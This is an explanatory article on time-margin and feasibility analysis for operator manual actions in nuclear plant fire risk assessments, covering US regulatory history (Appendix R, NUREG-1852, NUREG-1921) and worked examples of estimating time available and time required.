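# Feasibility and Time-Margin Analysis of Operator Actions

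## The question the analysis answers and how it arose

Feasibility and time-margin analysis is the part of a safety study that covers whether people could finish an emergency action before it stops being useful. It took its present form in the US nuclear power industry, largely through work on fires. A fire can burn the cables that let operators move a valve from the control room, so someone has to walk to the valve and turn it by hand. The analyst works out how long that person has and how long the job takes. If the job takes longer than the time available, the analyst must treat it as not done, even if the crew is skilled and has clear instructions.

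### Human actions in a risk model

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models the accident sequences a nuclear plant could suffer and estimates the likelihood of each. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a fire or a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each piece of equipment works or fails. Some sequences end with the reactor safely shut down and others with a damaged core. Owners and regulators add up the frequencies of the core-damage sequences to estimate how often such damage would occur, and use that estimate to decide what needs fixing.

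The outcome of many sequences depends on something a person does. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that identifies the human actions that matter and estimates how often they fail. The analyst enters the failure of a needed action in the model as a single event, called a human failure event, alongside equipment failures such as failed pumps and stuck valves. Each human failure event has a human error probability (HEP). An HEP of 0.01 means that operators would fail about once in a hundred such emergencies. An HEP of 1.0 means that the action gets no credit, as if nobody had tried it.

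Crediting an action that nobody could complete in time makes a plant look safer than it is. In an invented example, a fire disables a cooling valve once in 1,000 years of operation, and core damage follows unless an operator opens the valve by hand. With an HEP of 0.01, the analyst calculates that this sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years. But nobody timed the walk to the valve, and the operator would arrive after the damage had begun. The HEP should have been 1.0 and the frequency once in 1,000 years, which is 100 times higher than the analyst calculated. An owner who used the lower figure to rank sequences by how much each adds to the total frequency of core damage would probably spend money on fixing other sequences instead.

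Analysts estimate human error probabilities (HEPs) from conditions that help or hinder people, such as procedures, training, stress and the layout of the controls. A well-rehearsed action can rate well on nearly all of these even when there is not enough time to complete it. Analysts therefore have to check that there is enough time before they estimate the HEP.

### The timeline

The timeline starts at time zero, when the event occurs. Operators do not respond until an alarm, a reading, a procedure step or a plant condition prompts them to act. They then work out what is wrong and decide what to do, and someone carries out the action. After some point the action no longer helps, for example because the tank has run dry or the fuel has overheated. HRA gives each interval on this timeline a name and a symbol.

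| Term | Symbol | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System time window | Tsw | From the start of the event until the action no longer helps |
| Delay time | Tdelay | From the start of the event until operators acknowledge the cue |
| Time available | Tavail | Tsw − Tdelay |
| Cognition time | Tcog | Detecting the problem, diagnosing it and deciding what to do |
| Execution time | Texe | Traveling, fetching tools, putting on protective gear, operating equipment |
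| Time required | Treqd | Tcog + Texe |

On time alone, an action is possible only if Treqd is no greater than Tavail. Analysts express what is left over as a percentage of the time required:

Time margin = (Tavail − Treqd) / Treqd × 100%

Published documents do not all divide the timeline at the same points. The main US guide to manual actions in fires is *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), usually called NUREG-1852, its number in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) series of technical reports. In NUREG-1852, the available time begins when the cue appears, whereas in the table above it begins when operators acknowledge the cue. Any minutes between the cue and its acknowledgment therefore count as time required in NUREG-1852 and as delay in the table. The spare minutes are the same under both conventions, provided that the analyst counts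 this gap once, but the percentage margin differs because those minutes are divided by a different time required.

NUREG-1852 also defines implementation time broadly, to include collecting equipment and procedures, traveling, doing the job, and checking that it had its intended effect. The time to operate a valve by hand therefore includes confirming the effect after the operator has finished turning the handle.

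The kind of action also affects the cognition time. The NRC calls an action preventive if operators take it on entering the fire procedure, without further diagnosis. Often the fire itself is the only cue. A reactive action responds to an unwanted change in the plant, such as a valve that has closed because of damaged wiring. Operators must notice the change and find the right response in their procedures, so a reactive action needs more time for diagnosis than a preventive one.

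### Feasible and reliable

The NRC defines a feasible action as one that analysis and demonstration show people can perform within the available time, allowing for uncertainty in that time. A reliable action is a feasible one that different crews can repeat with a high success rate as conditions vary. NUREG-1852 gives the example of a crew that succeeds once in three attempts, which shows that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

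An action that passes the yes-or-no feasibility test can still be unreliable, and a PRA expresses its degree of reliability through the HEP. If one success in three were the true long-run rate, the action would pass the test but have an HEP of about 0.67, so it would provide very little protection. An action that fails the test gets an HEP of 1.0 and needs no further estimate.

NUREG-1852 contains no such probabilities. The NRC wrote it for a deterministic review, in which an action either meets a set of criteria or does not, and did not quantify "a high success rate." Reviewers instead look for spare time, on the reasoning that it lets a crew finish in time despite an early mistake, a dead radio or a colleague who works more slowly than the one in the demonstration. This seems sensible, but it does not establish how much a given number of spare minutes improves reliability.

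### From Browns Ferry to the proposed rule

The distinction between feasible and reliable came out of a long dispute over fire barriers. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged control, instrumentation and power cables belonging to redundant trains, the duplicate sets of equipment that let a plant shut down safely if one set fails. NRC investigators found that the cables ran too close together for the duplication to be effective.

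The NRC responded in 1980 with a fire protection regulation, section 50.48 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and with Appendix R, which contains detailed requirements for plants that had operating licenses before January 1, 1979. Paragraph III.G.2 of Appendix R covers redundant trains that share a fire area. One train must stay free of fire damage so that the plant can reach and hold hot shutdown, a state in which the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot and needs cooling. The paragraph gives the plant's owner three ways to achieve this:

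- a barrier with a three-hour fire rating between the trains
- more than 20 feet of horizontal separation with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic fire suppression
- a barrier with a one-hour rating, plus fire detectors and automatic fire suppression

None of these depends on an operator reaching a valve in time. But many plants already existed when the rule was issued, and the NRC knew that some would struggle to comply. It later approved many exemptions from Appendix R for 60 licensees, the companies that hold operating licenses.

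In the early 1990s, Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that many plants had installed, turned out not to resist fire for as long as the rule requires. The NRC told plants to upgrade it or comply in some other way. Several years later, inspectors began to find plants that had done neither. Some relied on operator manual actions, which are actions taken outside the main control room to reach or maintain safe shutdown, without ever asking the NRC to approve them. At a meeting in June 2002, a representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said that the practice was widespread and had become common before the Thermo-Lag problem. The representative said plants had understood past practice and NRC guidance to allow it, but the NRC's position was that it broke the rule.

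The NRC's *Rulemaking Plan on Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions* (2003) concluded that many plants had a compliance problem and proposed to solve it by writing acceptable manual actions into Appendix R. It also acknowledged that relying on operators instead of a passive barrier can raise risk. The increase might be minimal for some simple actions, but it could be significant for others unless those actions were feasible.

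The NRC published the proposal, *Fire Protection Program* (2005), in March of that year. It would have made manual actions a fourth option under paragraph III.G.2 if the fire area had detectors and automatic suppression. The licensee would have had to draw up a timeline from the first detection of the fire to the point at which the plant could reach and hold hot shutdown. It would also have needed written procedures, trained operators, enough staff on site at all times and periodic demonstrations by an established crew. A draft regulatory guide, DG-1136, described a method of meeting these criteria.

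The timeline also had to include a margin of spare time, a requirement that was added late. In *Withdraw Proposed Rulemaking*, a paper to the Commission, Reyes (2006), the agency's executive director for operations, traced the criteria to guidance that NRC inspectors already used and that the Nuclear Energy Institute had endorsed as reasonable. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of experts that advises the Commission, then asked whether feasible actions would also be reliable, and staff added the time margin in response.

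### How the rule ended

Fourteen individuals and organizations submitted about 80 comments. Industry objected to the time margin and to the requirement for automatic suppression, which it called costly and of no clear benefit to safety. It said plants without such systems would simply ask for exemptions. Public interest groups wanted the existing regulation left unchanged.

The staff insisted on keeping automatic suppression because two of the three existing options already required it, and Reyes argued that a manual-action option without it would negate the protections already in Appendix R. The NRC had proposed the rule to reduce the number of exemption requests, but the staff concluded from the comments that only a limited number of licensees could fully meet it and the rest would need exemptions. On January 12, 2006, Reyes recommended withdrawing the rule. The Commission's secretary,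 Vietti-Cook (2006), recorded its approval in *Staff Requirements* on February 8, and the Federal Register (2006) published the notice of withdrawal on March 6.

The rule failed because it would not have reduced paperwork as intended. The NRC still regarded the criteria as valid and did not conclude that manual actions were unworkable. But it insisted that paragraph III.G.2 had never permitted manual actions in place of barriers or separation without an approved exemption. Plants that relied on unapproved manual actions had six months to begin correcting the problem to avoid enforcement action. They could comply with Appendix R as written, apply for an exemption, or switch to a risk-based fire protection program.

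### Two guides for two routes

Those choices explain why there are two guides. Exemption requests would keep coming, and reviewers needed a consistent basis for judging them, which NUREG-1852 provided when it was published in October 2007. It keeps the title of DG-1136 and sets criteria for time, working conditions, equipment, procedures, staffing and demonstrations.

The risk-based route had opened in July 2004, when a regulation took effect that lets plants adopt the NFPA 805 standard in place of the Appendix R requirements. The NRC made the change voluntary and offered leniency in enforcement as an incentive. By the end of 2005, according to Reyes, 37 plants had declared that they intended to switch. A plant that takes this route needs a PRA good enough to support decisions about fire, which requires HEPs for people working during a fire.

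Those HEPs were hard to obtain. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, had published a joint method for fire PRA in 2005. It covered how to identify human failure events and assign them rough, deliberately pessimistic screening values, but not how to reach a best estimate. A second joint project began in 2007 and produced the *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (NUREG-1921) in July 2012. The project team tested parts of the method at two plants and submitted a draft for peer review and public comment.

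NUREG-1921 brought the feasibility question into the PRA. Analysts first assess feasibility when they define a human failure event, then return to it in the qualitative analysis before calculating an HEP. They can then quantify the event by screening, scoping, or detailed analysis, in increasing order of effort. An analyst using NUREG-1921 and a reviewer using NUREG-1852 may both ask whether the same operator can reach the same valve in time. The reviewer uses the answer to decide whether to accept the action, while the analyst must also estimate how often the action would fail.

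### What binds a plant, and the position in 2026

A US plant's legal obligations come from laws, NRC regulations, licenses and orders. Section 50.48, an NRC regulation, makes paragraph III.G of Appendix R binding on plants with operating licenses issued before 1979. The licenses of newer plants impose largely the same requirements.

Neither NUREG-1852 nor NUREG-1921 is binding. The NRC states in NUREG-1852 that an action that meets its criteria does not necessarily comply with the fire regulations. When the agency announced the draft in the Federal Register (2006), it had already explained that the document would not settle when a plant may use manual actions instead of barriers, and that licensees had to consult section 50.48 and their own licenses for that. EPRI and NRC state that NUREG-1921 does not set regulatory requirements, and that the NRC's part in it does not imply approval of any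 plant's analysis. In the regulatory issue summary it sent to licensees in June 2006, after the withdrawal, the NRC described what staff expected but required no specific action or reply. DG-1136 remained a draft. Still, a plant that seeks an exemption would be unwise to ignore NUREG-1852, since NRC staff may use it to judge the request.

In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, still carried both the Appendix R requirement and the NFPA 805 alternative. The move to NFPA 805 appears to be over. The NRC approved the first NFPA 805 program, at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, in June 2010, has approved 26 more since, and expects no further applicants. The NRC's page for NUREG-1921 (NRC, 2012) lists one supplement, from January 2020, on fires that force operators to abandon the control room. The NRC's *Related Documents About Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions*,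 last updated in March 2023, lists no successor to NUREG-1852.

This could change. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance, as Power Magazine reported, and the agency responded on July 1, 2026 with a package of 17 measures. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* is an NRC proposed rule and is not currently binding. But it would amend Part 50 of the Code, which contains section 50.48 and Appendix R, so anyone who relies on either should check the current text.

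## Finding the time available

In an invented example, a fire starts at minute 0 and disables the remote control of a cooling valve. Core damage begins at minute 60 unless an operator opens the valve by hand. The operators acknowledge the cue at minute 15. Subtracting the delay time (Tdelay) from the system time window (Tsw) gives the time available (Tavail):

Tavail = Tsw − Tdelay = 60 − 15 = 45 minutes

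The arithmetic is simple, but the deadline and the delay both depend on choices the analyst has to make and defend. The delay is usually harder to determine.

### Setting the deadline

The analyst first defines the action and what counts as success. EPRI and NRC divide the success criterion into cognition and execution, and execution usually consists of steps in a procedure. For the valve, the operators must recognize that cooling has stopped, decide to restore it locally and turn the handwheel. The criterion should also specify how far the valve must open, since that determines the water flow.

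The analyst then chooses the undesired end state, the outcome the action is meant to prevent. In NUREG-1921, this is typically irreversible damage to the core or a component. Core damage and component damage can be many minutes apart. Suppose the pump behind the closed valve overheats and fails at minute 40, and the plant has no other source of cooling water. Opening the valve at minute 50 would achieve nothing, even though the core is still intact. Tsw is therefore 40 minutes instead of 60, and Tavail falls from 45 minutes to 25.

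A different success criterion can also move the deadline. Suppose full flow prevents core damage if it starts by minute 60, but half flow has to start by minute 45 because it removes heat more slowly. An analyst who counts a half-open valve as success must use a Tsw of 45 minutes, which leaves 30 minutes. The example assumes that water reaches the core as soon as the valve opens. If it took four minutes to arrive, the valve would have to open by minute 56 for full flow to start in time.

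Sometimes the deadline for one action is the cue for another. EPRI and NRC describe a feedwater action that operators must complete before the plant reaches the cues for "feed and bleed," a fallback in which they pump water into the reactor coolant system and let hot coolant out through relief valves. An analyst who used core damage as the deadline for the feedwater action would overstate the time available by including time set aside for feed and bleed.

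Tsw usually comes from a thermal-hydraulic calculation, which simulates how heat and water move through the plant after the event. Engineers run it without the operator action and note when the core or component reaches its damage limit. They can then rerun it with the action later each time, until the action no longer prevents the damage. Tsw can also come from reactor vendors' studies or calculations of how quickly a room heats up. Early in a project, the analyst may have to estimate Tsw using engineering judgment and replace the estimate later.

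Both inputs must also use the same time zero. EPRI and NRC allow it to be either the start of the fire or the reactor trip, the rapid shutdown of the chain reaction. Fire PRAs typically assume the two coincide, although EPRI and NRC acknowledge that they rarely do. Suppose the reactor trips 5 minutes after the fire starts. If the analyst counts Tsw from the start of the fire (60 minutes) but the delay from the trip (10 minutes), the subtraction gives 50 minutes, but the crew has only 45.

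The term "total time available" can cause a larger error. In its list of timing inputs, NUREG-1921 uses it for Tsw, the whole period from the initiating event to the undesired end state. An analyst who compared the time required with Tsw would leave out the delay and give the valve crew 60 minutes.

### Why the deadline is a fixed input

EPRI and NRC treat Tsw as a "static input" when they quantify human error, so each scenario has one value. This is reasonable because the deadline depends on the heat in the fuel and the water in the tanks, not on how fast the crew works. The analyst can then represent differences between crews in the time required.

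Tsw depends on the scenario, end state and success criterion. Even when these are specified, the calculated value is uncertain. In NUREG-1852, the NRC suggests allowing for how quickly the fire grows, how soon detectors respond and how air flows through the area. NUREG-1921 addresses these uncertainties in its discussion of the delay, and cautions that the fire PRA's statistics on how long fires burn often include them already. The NRC's later *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) represents time available as a probability distribution instead of a single value.

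### When no cue survives

The delay ends with a cue, so the analyst must identify one and check that the fire does not disable it. EPRI and NRC define the primary cue as the first cue that operators receive and respond to. A secondary cue comes later or only confirms the primary one. If the fire destroys the primary cue, operators may still act on a later one, but the delay is longer.

An action gets credit only if at least one channel of instrumentation or alarms survives the fire. HRA analysts assume that operators act only in response to a cue, so if the fire destroys every cue, the delay never ends and the HEP is 1.0, however long the system time window is.

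To show that an instrument would still work during a fire, the plant's engineers trace the cables that connect it to the control room. If they do not know where a cable runs, the analyst may be unable to credit the action that depends on it. In the PRA model, a fire that disables the key indication fails the action just as an operator's mistake would. In early calculations, analysts often assume that a fire burns out the entire room and every instrument in it that is not known to be protected.

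Plants already protect some instruments under Appendix R, but those instruments do not support every operator action in a PRA. EPRI and NRC give the example of the refueling water storage tank, which supplies emergency cooling water. The Appendix R analysis may not require the tank's level reading, because it does not cover fires that cause a loss of coolant. A PRA includes those fires, and can credit operators with switching the pumps to recirculated water as the tank runs low only if the level reading is available.

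The fire may also damage only some of the instruments, which does not rule out the action but can make it much less likely to succeed. In one of the detailed methods in NUREG-1921, a crew left with only the minimum set of instruments has a 0.05 probability of failing in cognition if it has trained on interpreting instruments during a fire, and 0.5 if it has not. Neither figure includes credit for correcting the error.

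### What the delay contains

Some delays are mostly physical. If the cue is a low-level alarm on a tank, Tdelay includes the time the tank takes to drain to the alarm level. Suppose the tank in the example holds 60 cubic meters of water above that level and loses 5 cubic meters a minute. The alarm then sounds at minute 12, and the operators acknowledge it at minute 15.

The rate at which the refueling water storage tank drains depends on which pumps are running. In a worked example on a small loss-of-coolant accident, the NRC calculated the time to reach a low tank level separately for three pump configurations. If the action stops being useful when the tank runs dry, faster draining brings forward both the alarm and the deadline, so the earlier alarm does not necessarily give the crew more time.

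If the cue is a step in a procedure, Tdelay is the time the crew takes to reach that step. This time varies between plants, even for the same fire and the same valve. After a reactor trip, operators work through emergency operating procedures, which are based on the plant's symptoms, whatever their cause. At some plants, operators carry out the fire procedures at the same time. At others, they finish the emergency procedures first or combine the two sets. Sometimes the shift supervisor decides. The written procedures may not specify which approach a plant uses, so an analyst has to interview operators.

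The emergency procedures can also cause a long delay in responding to an alarm, even one that sounds on time. Operators generally give priority to cues that the procedures tell them to monitor continuously, then to those that the procedures tell them to check at a particular step. They may ignore other alarms until the plant is stable.

Analysts often start from an action in the plant's existing PRA for events other than fires, which has its own delay. If the fire procedures delay the emergency procedures, EPRI and NRC advise adding the average time that the fire procedures take, typically about 30 minutes, to the delay in the PRA. If the 15-minute delay in the example had come from such a PRA, the adjusted delay would be 45 minutes, leaving only 15 minutes for an action that needs 25 (5 for diagnosis and 20 to open the valve). Because a flat 30 minutes is a crude correction, timing the procedures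 at the plant would be worthwhile in a case like this.

For preventive actions, which respond to the fire itself, the delay usually ends when the fire alarm goes off or when someone confirms the fire at the scene. The delay can be much longer if the information has to come from elsewhere in the plant. When control room staff need a colleague to read a local gauge and report back, Tdelay includes the time to obtain the reading.

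A fire can also force the crew to leave the control room. Deciding to leave and transferring control to another panel reduce the time available for later actions. Fire modeling can help estimate when the room becomes uninhabitable, for example when the heat flux 1.8 meters above the floor exceeds 1 kilowatt per square meter, roughly the level at which skin begins to hurt. It is harder to estimate when a crew will leave because it can no longer control the plant from the room, since the criteria may be unclear and the decision may rest with the shift supervisor.

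### Sorting false indications

Fire can burn the insulation off instrument cables and cause short circuits, which may set off alarms or produce false readings. The crew then has to work out which indications to believe. EPRI and NRC tell analysts to extend the delay when this is likely, but do not give a standard number of minutes.

How long the crew takes to sort good readings from bad depends partly on how many other instruments they can check. A steam generator may have three or four channels measuring the same water level, and operators will probably suspect a single channel that disagrees with the rest. If several channels drift, it is harder to tell which are right. Operators can also check whether a reading is physically consistent with other evidence. A sudden high temperature reading at the core exit is suspect if the temperature wasn't rising beforehand and coolant temperatures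 elsewhere are steady.

A false indication can change the time available as well as use it up. EPRI and NRC give the example of a procedure step that tells operators to stop the low-pressure injection pumps if reactor coolant pressure is above 275 pounds per square inch. If the reading is false, following the step could leave the core without cooling. The original Tsw may then no longer apply, because the engineers calculated it for a plant with those pumps running.

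Analysts model only some of these cases. To meet the middle of the three capability levels in the PRA standard, they only have to consider false cues from a single instrument. Yet the fires at Browns Ferry and at the Narora plant in India showed that many false signals can occur together. EPRI and NRC acknowledge that no HRA method can directly account for how much these signals would distract a crew, and suggest varying the timing to see how the results change. The problem may be smaller for actions needed late in an accident, since some false signals that appear soon after the fire starts may have stopped by then.

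### Where the delay ends

NUREG-1921 is inconsistent about when Tdelay ends. In the formal definition, the delay ends when operators acknowledge the cue. Elsewhere in the same section, and in the later section on calculating the time margin, it lasts until the cue "is received." In an appendix, it ends when the cue "is reached." The difference matters when operators do not acknowledge an alarm at once, as in the example, where they take three minutes.

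Cognition time (Tcog) also includes detection, which the NRC defines in IDHEAS-ECA as noticing cues or gathering information. The three minutes between the alarm and its acknowledgment could therefore go into either Tdelay or Tcog. With 5 minutes for diagnosis after acknowledgment and 20 minutes to open the valve, there are four possible results:

| Tdelay ends at | Tcog starts at | Tavail (min) | Time required (min) | Spare time (min) |
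|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment (minute 15) | Acknowledgment | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Alarm (minute 12) | Alarm | 48 | 28 | 20 |
| Alarm (minute 12) | Acknowledgment | 48 | 25 | 23, gap omitted |
| Acknowledgment (minute 15) | Alarm | 45 | 28 | 17, gap counted twice |

The time margin is correct only if Tcog starts when Tdelay ends. Leaving out a gap between them is more dangerous than counting an overlap twice, because it makes the action look easier than it is. This could easily happen if one person took the alarm time from a thermal-hydraulic calculation and another timed a simulator crew from when it acknowledged the alarm.

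An analyst could also count the gap twice by following NUREG-1921 closely. Its definition of Tdelay includes delays in responding to the cue, but its advice on interviewing operators includes expected delays in detecting and responding to cues in the crew response time, which is another name for the time required. False indications raise the same problem. NUREG-1921 tells analysts to extend the delay for them, and elsewhere lists misleading indications as a reason to increase cognition time. Both may be right if the false signals slow the crew before and after it acknowledges the real cue, but the analyst must not count the same minutes twice.

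### A cue that comes ten minutes later

EPRI and NRC call the delay after a fire a source of modeling uncertainty, meaning that analysts do not know which description of the crew's behavior is correct. For example, the crew might finish the fire procedure before its other work, or do both at once. Timing more crews on an assumed sequence of steps would not resolve this uncertainty if a real crew followed a different sequence.

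One way to deal with the uncertainty is to repeat the calculation with a different delay. If the operators in the example acknowledge the cue 10 minutes later, at minute 25, the deadline is still minute 60, so Tavail is 60 − 25 = 35 minutes. The crew still needs 25 minutes to diagnose the problem and open the valve, so the spare time halves from 20 minutes to 10, although Tavail falls by only 22%, from 45 minutes to 35.

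## Estimating the time required

The crew in the running example typically needs 25 minutes, of which 5 are cognition time (Tcog) and 20 are execution time (Texe). The slowest crew takes 35 minutes to open the valve, which raises the time required (Treqd) to 5 + 35 = 40 minutes.

Analysts cannot start a fire at a real plant to time the crew's response, so they estimate the time required from training records, rehearsals and the judgment of people who know the job. Each of these sources leaves out something that could slow a crew in a real fire.

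### Timing the diagnosis

EPRI and NRC consider simulator observations the best source for Tcog. The analyst watches a crew respond to the accident in the plant's training simulator and notes when it acknowledges the cue and when it decides what to do. This works even when the action is to operate a valve in the plant, because the diagnosis usually takes place in the control room. If someone has to diagnose the problem at a local panel, the analyst can rehearse the diagnosis there or ask operators how long it would take.

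When the fire leaves the relevant instruments undamaged, EPRI and NRC expect the diagnosis to take about as long as it would without a fire, since the emergency procedures are based on symptoms. The analyst can then start from the diagnosis time in the plant's existing PRA. That figure is much less useful if some of the instruments have failed. Simulator runs help most in these cases, but such cases are also the hardest to simulate, and part of the estimate may still rest on judgment.

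A simulator run can also leave out the failure that delays the crew. In the draft NRC report *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra describe a cable fault and fire at the H.B. Robinson plant. A valve closed and cut off backup cooling to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. The operators took about 39 minutes to recognize the problem and reopen the valve. They had hundreds of alarms to attend to, and in the similar scenarios they had practiced on the simulator, this valve stayed open. Most of those 39 minutes would count as delay in the terms used here, because the crew had not yet acknowledged the cue. But an analyst who had timed the crew in the practiced scenarios would have missed them entirely.

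### Timing the work in the plant

For Texe, the analyst can arrange a walk-through, in which operators go through the action at its real location while someone times them. Suppose the 20 minutes in the example break down as follows:

- 4 minutes to collect a key, a radio and the procedure
- 6 minutes to walk to the valve
- 8 minutes to turn the handwheel
- 2 minutes to confirm with the control room that water is flowing

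Opening the valve while the reactor is running could be unsafe, so the operator may only be able to stand beside it and describe the job. The walk-through would then measure 12 of the 20 minutes, and the analyst would have to estimate the other 8. The NRC prefers that plants time such steps when they can do so safely, for example during a shutdown or when the system is out of service. If they can't, it suggests collecting several independent judgments.

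The NRC also warns plants not to make the demonstration easier than the real job. Plants should leave tools where they normally keep them, and if their handwheels tend to be stiff, the demonstration should assume a stiff one. Operators should start from where they would typically be when the fire broke out, which may be the far side of the site. If they would need breathing apparatus, they should put it on and communicate through it. The plant should choose the crew at random, not only from those that trained most recently. Ideally several crews would take part, but EPRI and the NRC accept one if that is all the plant can spare.

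Even a careful walk-through leaves out some effects of a fire. Smoke may slow the operator, and charged fire hoses may block the way. The fire may also force a detour or cut power to electric locks, so the operator has to go back for a key. The PRA may include fires in several places that each require a different route, and a single walk-through covers only one.

Job performance measures (JPMs), which are timed training tasks, can provide times for many more crews than an analyst could observe. The analyst needs to check when the clock started and stopped. In the example, a JPM that begins with the operator already at the valve omits 10 minutes of the job. Training exercises and earlier demonstrations for Appendix R are also useful, but they need the same check.

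In a talk-through, operators and trainers estimate the times without performing the action. EPRI and NRC advise asking more than one person, and breaking the action into tasks and locations and discussing what might slow each task before anyone estimates a time. Because the people asked may never have done the job during a fire, their estimates are probably weaker evidence than measured times. But a talk-through can reveal habits that the procedures do not mention. Some operators act before an expected alarm sounds, or leave the emergency procedures once they think the diagnosis is clear.

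An analyst can also use the time for a similar action. The task, its timing, the travel distance and the working conditions should all be close to those of the action under study. This is safest when the time used is an upper limit. For example, if opening a larger valve in the next room takes 25 minutes, the analyst can reasonably assume that opening the smaller one takes no longer, provided the fire does not affect the route.

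### Which crew's time to use

EPRI and NRC advise analysts to collect a range of times as well as an average, especially when the time required is close to the time available. In their example, the quickest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but in a job performance measure (JPM), all 65 crews completed the job within 35 minutes. EPRI and NRC say the analyst should use 35 minutes, not 20.

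This advice does not fit easily with their definitions. They describe both Tcog and Texe as "nominal" times, which would normally mean a typical crew's times, but 35 minutes is a limit that every crew met. Using this limit in the running example raises the time required from 25 minutes to 40. An analyst should therefore state which crew a figure describes, because a reader could easily mistake a worst case for an average.

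The 65 results are strong evidence, but they do not establish that every crew would finish within 35 minutes. If a fraction *p* of crews would take longer, the chance that 65 randomly chosen crews would all finish in time is (1 − *p*)^65, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.045. The record is therefore compatible with about one crew in 22 needing more than 35 minutes, even under training conditions. It also gives only a limit that the crews met, so the slowest may have taken 34 minutes or 28.

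The exact range matters less when there is plenty of time. EPRI and NRC consider a system time window of 6 hours with a cue at 90 minutes, which leaves 270 minutes. An estimate of 35 or 40 minutes is good enough in this case, and finding the quickest crew's time would not change the result. When a few minutes could change the result, EPRI and NRC suggest starting with the longer time and collecting better data only if the action turns out to matter to the PRA. The analyst could also calculate the HEP for several times.

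### Adding up several tasks

Many actions involve more than one task, and the total time depends on who does each task and what has to happen before it. The NRC accounts for this in NUREG-1852 with timelines that show each task as a bar, starting when the necessary people and equipment are ready.

In a variant of the example, someone has to open an electrical breaker before anyone turns the handwheel, so that damaged wiring cannot drive the valve shut again. Getting to the breaker and opening it takes 12 minutes. The valve operator needs 10 minutes to collect equipment and reach the valve, then another 10 to open it and confirm the flow.

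| Arrangement | Execution time | Time required with 5 minutes of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One operator does the breaker, then the whole valve job | 12 + 20 = 32 min | 37 min |
| Two operators, with the handwheel waiting for the breaker | 12 + 10 = 22 min | 27 min |
| Two operators, if neither task had to wait for the other | The longer of 12 and 20 = 20 min | 25 min |

The time required for consecutive tasks is the sum of their durations. Parallel tasks take as long as the longer one, unless one has to wait for the other. In the second row, the valve operator arrives after 10 minutes and waits 2 minutes for the breaker. If the control room then needs a minute to tell the operator that the breaker is open, the time required rises to 28 minutes. Timing the two tasks separately would miss both delays.

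Adding a second operator therefore cuts the time required by less than half. In a field study that Xing and colleagues cite, two-person crews took about 23 minutes to complete the essential tasks at a low-hazard building fire, and four-person crews took about 16. Doubling the crew cut the time by 30%.

Averages can also mislead when two operators work in parallel. If each is equally likely to take 10 or 20 minutes, independently of the other, each averages 15 minutes. But both finish in 10 minutes only a quarter of the time, so the pair averages 17.5 minutes. For tasks done in sequence, adding the slowest time for each task may give a total longer than any crew would take, since the crew that is slowest at diagnosis may be quick in the plant. Timing each crew from the cue to the final check avoids both problems.

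Reactive actions are harder to place on the timeline because each needs its own diagnosis. Damaged wiring may close the valve before the crew has located the fire or when it is partway through its response. The NRC tells analysts to assume the failure happens at the moment that leaves the least time to respond. They also have to consider what the operators are already doing at that moment. In the example, the crew finishes its diagnosis at minute 20. If the only available operator is busy with a preventive action until minute 24, the valve opens at minute 44 instead of minute 40, and the time required is 29 minutes instead of 25.

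A preventive action can also turn into a reactive one. Operators may set out to remove power from a valve before the fire can affect it, but find that the valve has already moved. If that could reasonably happen, the NRC wants the estimate to include the time needed to return the valve to its proper position.

Each action in a sequence may also have its own deadline. A crew could finish all its tasks before core damage and still lose a pump because it restored the pump's cooling too late. The NRC therefore allows either one timeline for the whole set of actions or a separate time limit for each.

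### Comparing estimates with recorded times

Published data can help an analyst judge whether an estimate is realistic. IDHEAS-DATA has one table on how the time needed for an action varies and another on the conditions that lengthen or shorten it. The tables contain only a small part of the timing data that NRC staff have collected, and many of the studies are from outside the nuclear industry.

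Xing and colleagues list these average times, among others:

| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure steps in nuclear operators' emergency training | 7.75 s (simple) | 62.33 s (complex) | 8.0 |
| Each procedure instruction, nuclear crews | 9 s (experienced with the plant design) | 16 s (no experience with it) | 1.8 |
| Complex decision | 831 s (few interruptions) | 1,703 s (frequent interruptions) | 2.0 |
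| Replacing a tank's transmission | 73.5 min (ordinary uniform) | 125.9 min (chemical protective suit) | 1.7 |

The size of the first ratio suggests that counting procedure steps is a poor way to estimate diagnosis time. For operators taking a qualifying examination, Xing and colleagues give an equation that relates time to an index of how complex the step is:

Time in seconds = 44.76 × complexity index − 44.6

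At an index of 2, the equation gives about 45 seconds. The equation should not be used much below an index of 1.279, the value for the simplest steps in the data, because at an index of 1 the predicted time is almost zero.

The protective suit matters more for Texe. If the same ratio applied to the valve, a job that takes 20 minutes in ordinary clothing would take about 34 in a suit, nearly as long as the slowest crew takes. The ratio probably does not apply directly, since changing a tank's transmission is heavy mechanical work and a military chemical suit is different from an operator's protective equipment. But it is a good reason to repeat a walk-through in the right equipment instead of just adding a minute or two for getting dressed.

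It would also be unsafe to assume that crews speed up when time is short. In a study of four nuclear crews, urgent scenarios took an average of 13 minutes and less urgent ones took 12. With so few crews, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the scenarios may have differed in difficulty. Still, the result does not support shortening a time estimate on the grounds that operators will hurry.

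Individual numbers in the draft also need checking before anyone relies on them. For example, it gives soldiers' simple reaction times as 392 seconds without a protective suit and 438 seconds with one, but the unit is almost certainly milliseconds.

Averages like these come mostly from people who finished the task. Testing crews against a deadline can show how often they do not finish in time. Xing and colleagues report one such test from what they call the International HRA Benchmarking Study. Crews lost the normal water supply to the steam generators and had to start feed and bleed, the fallback method of cooling, before the steam generators dried out. Seven out of ten crews did not start it in time.

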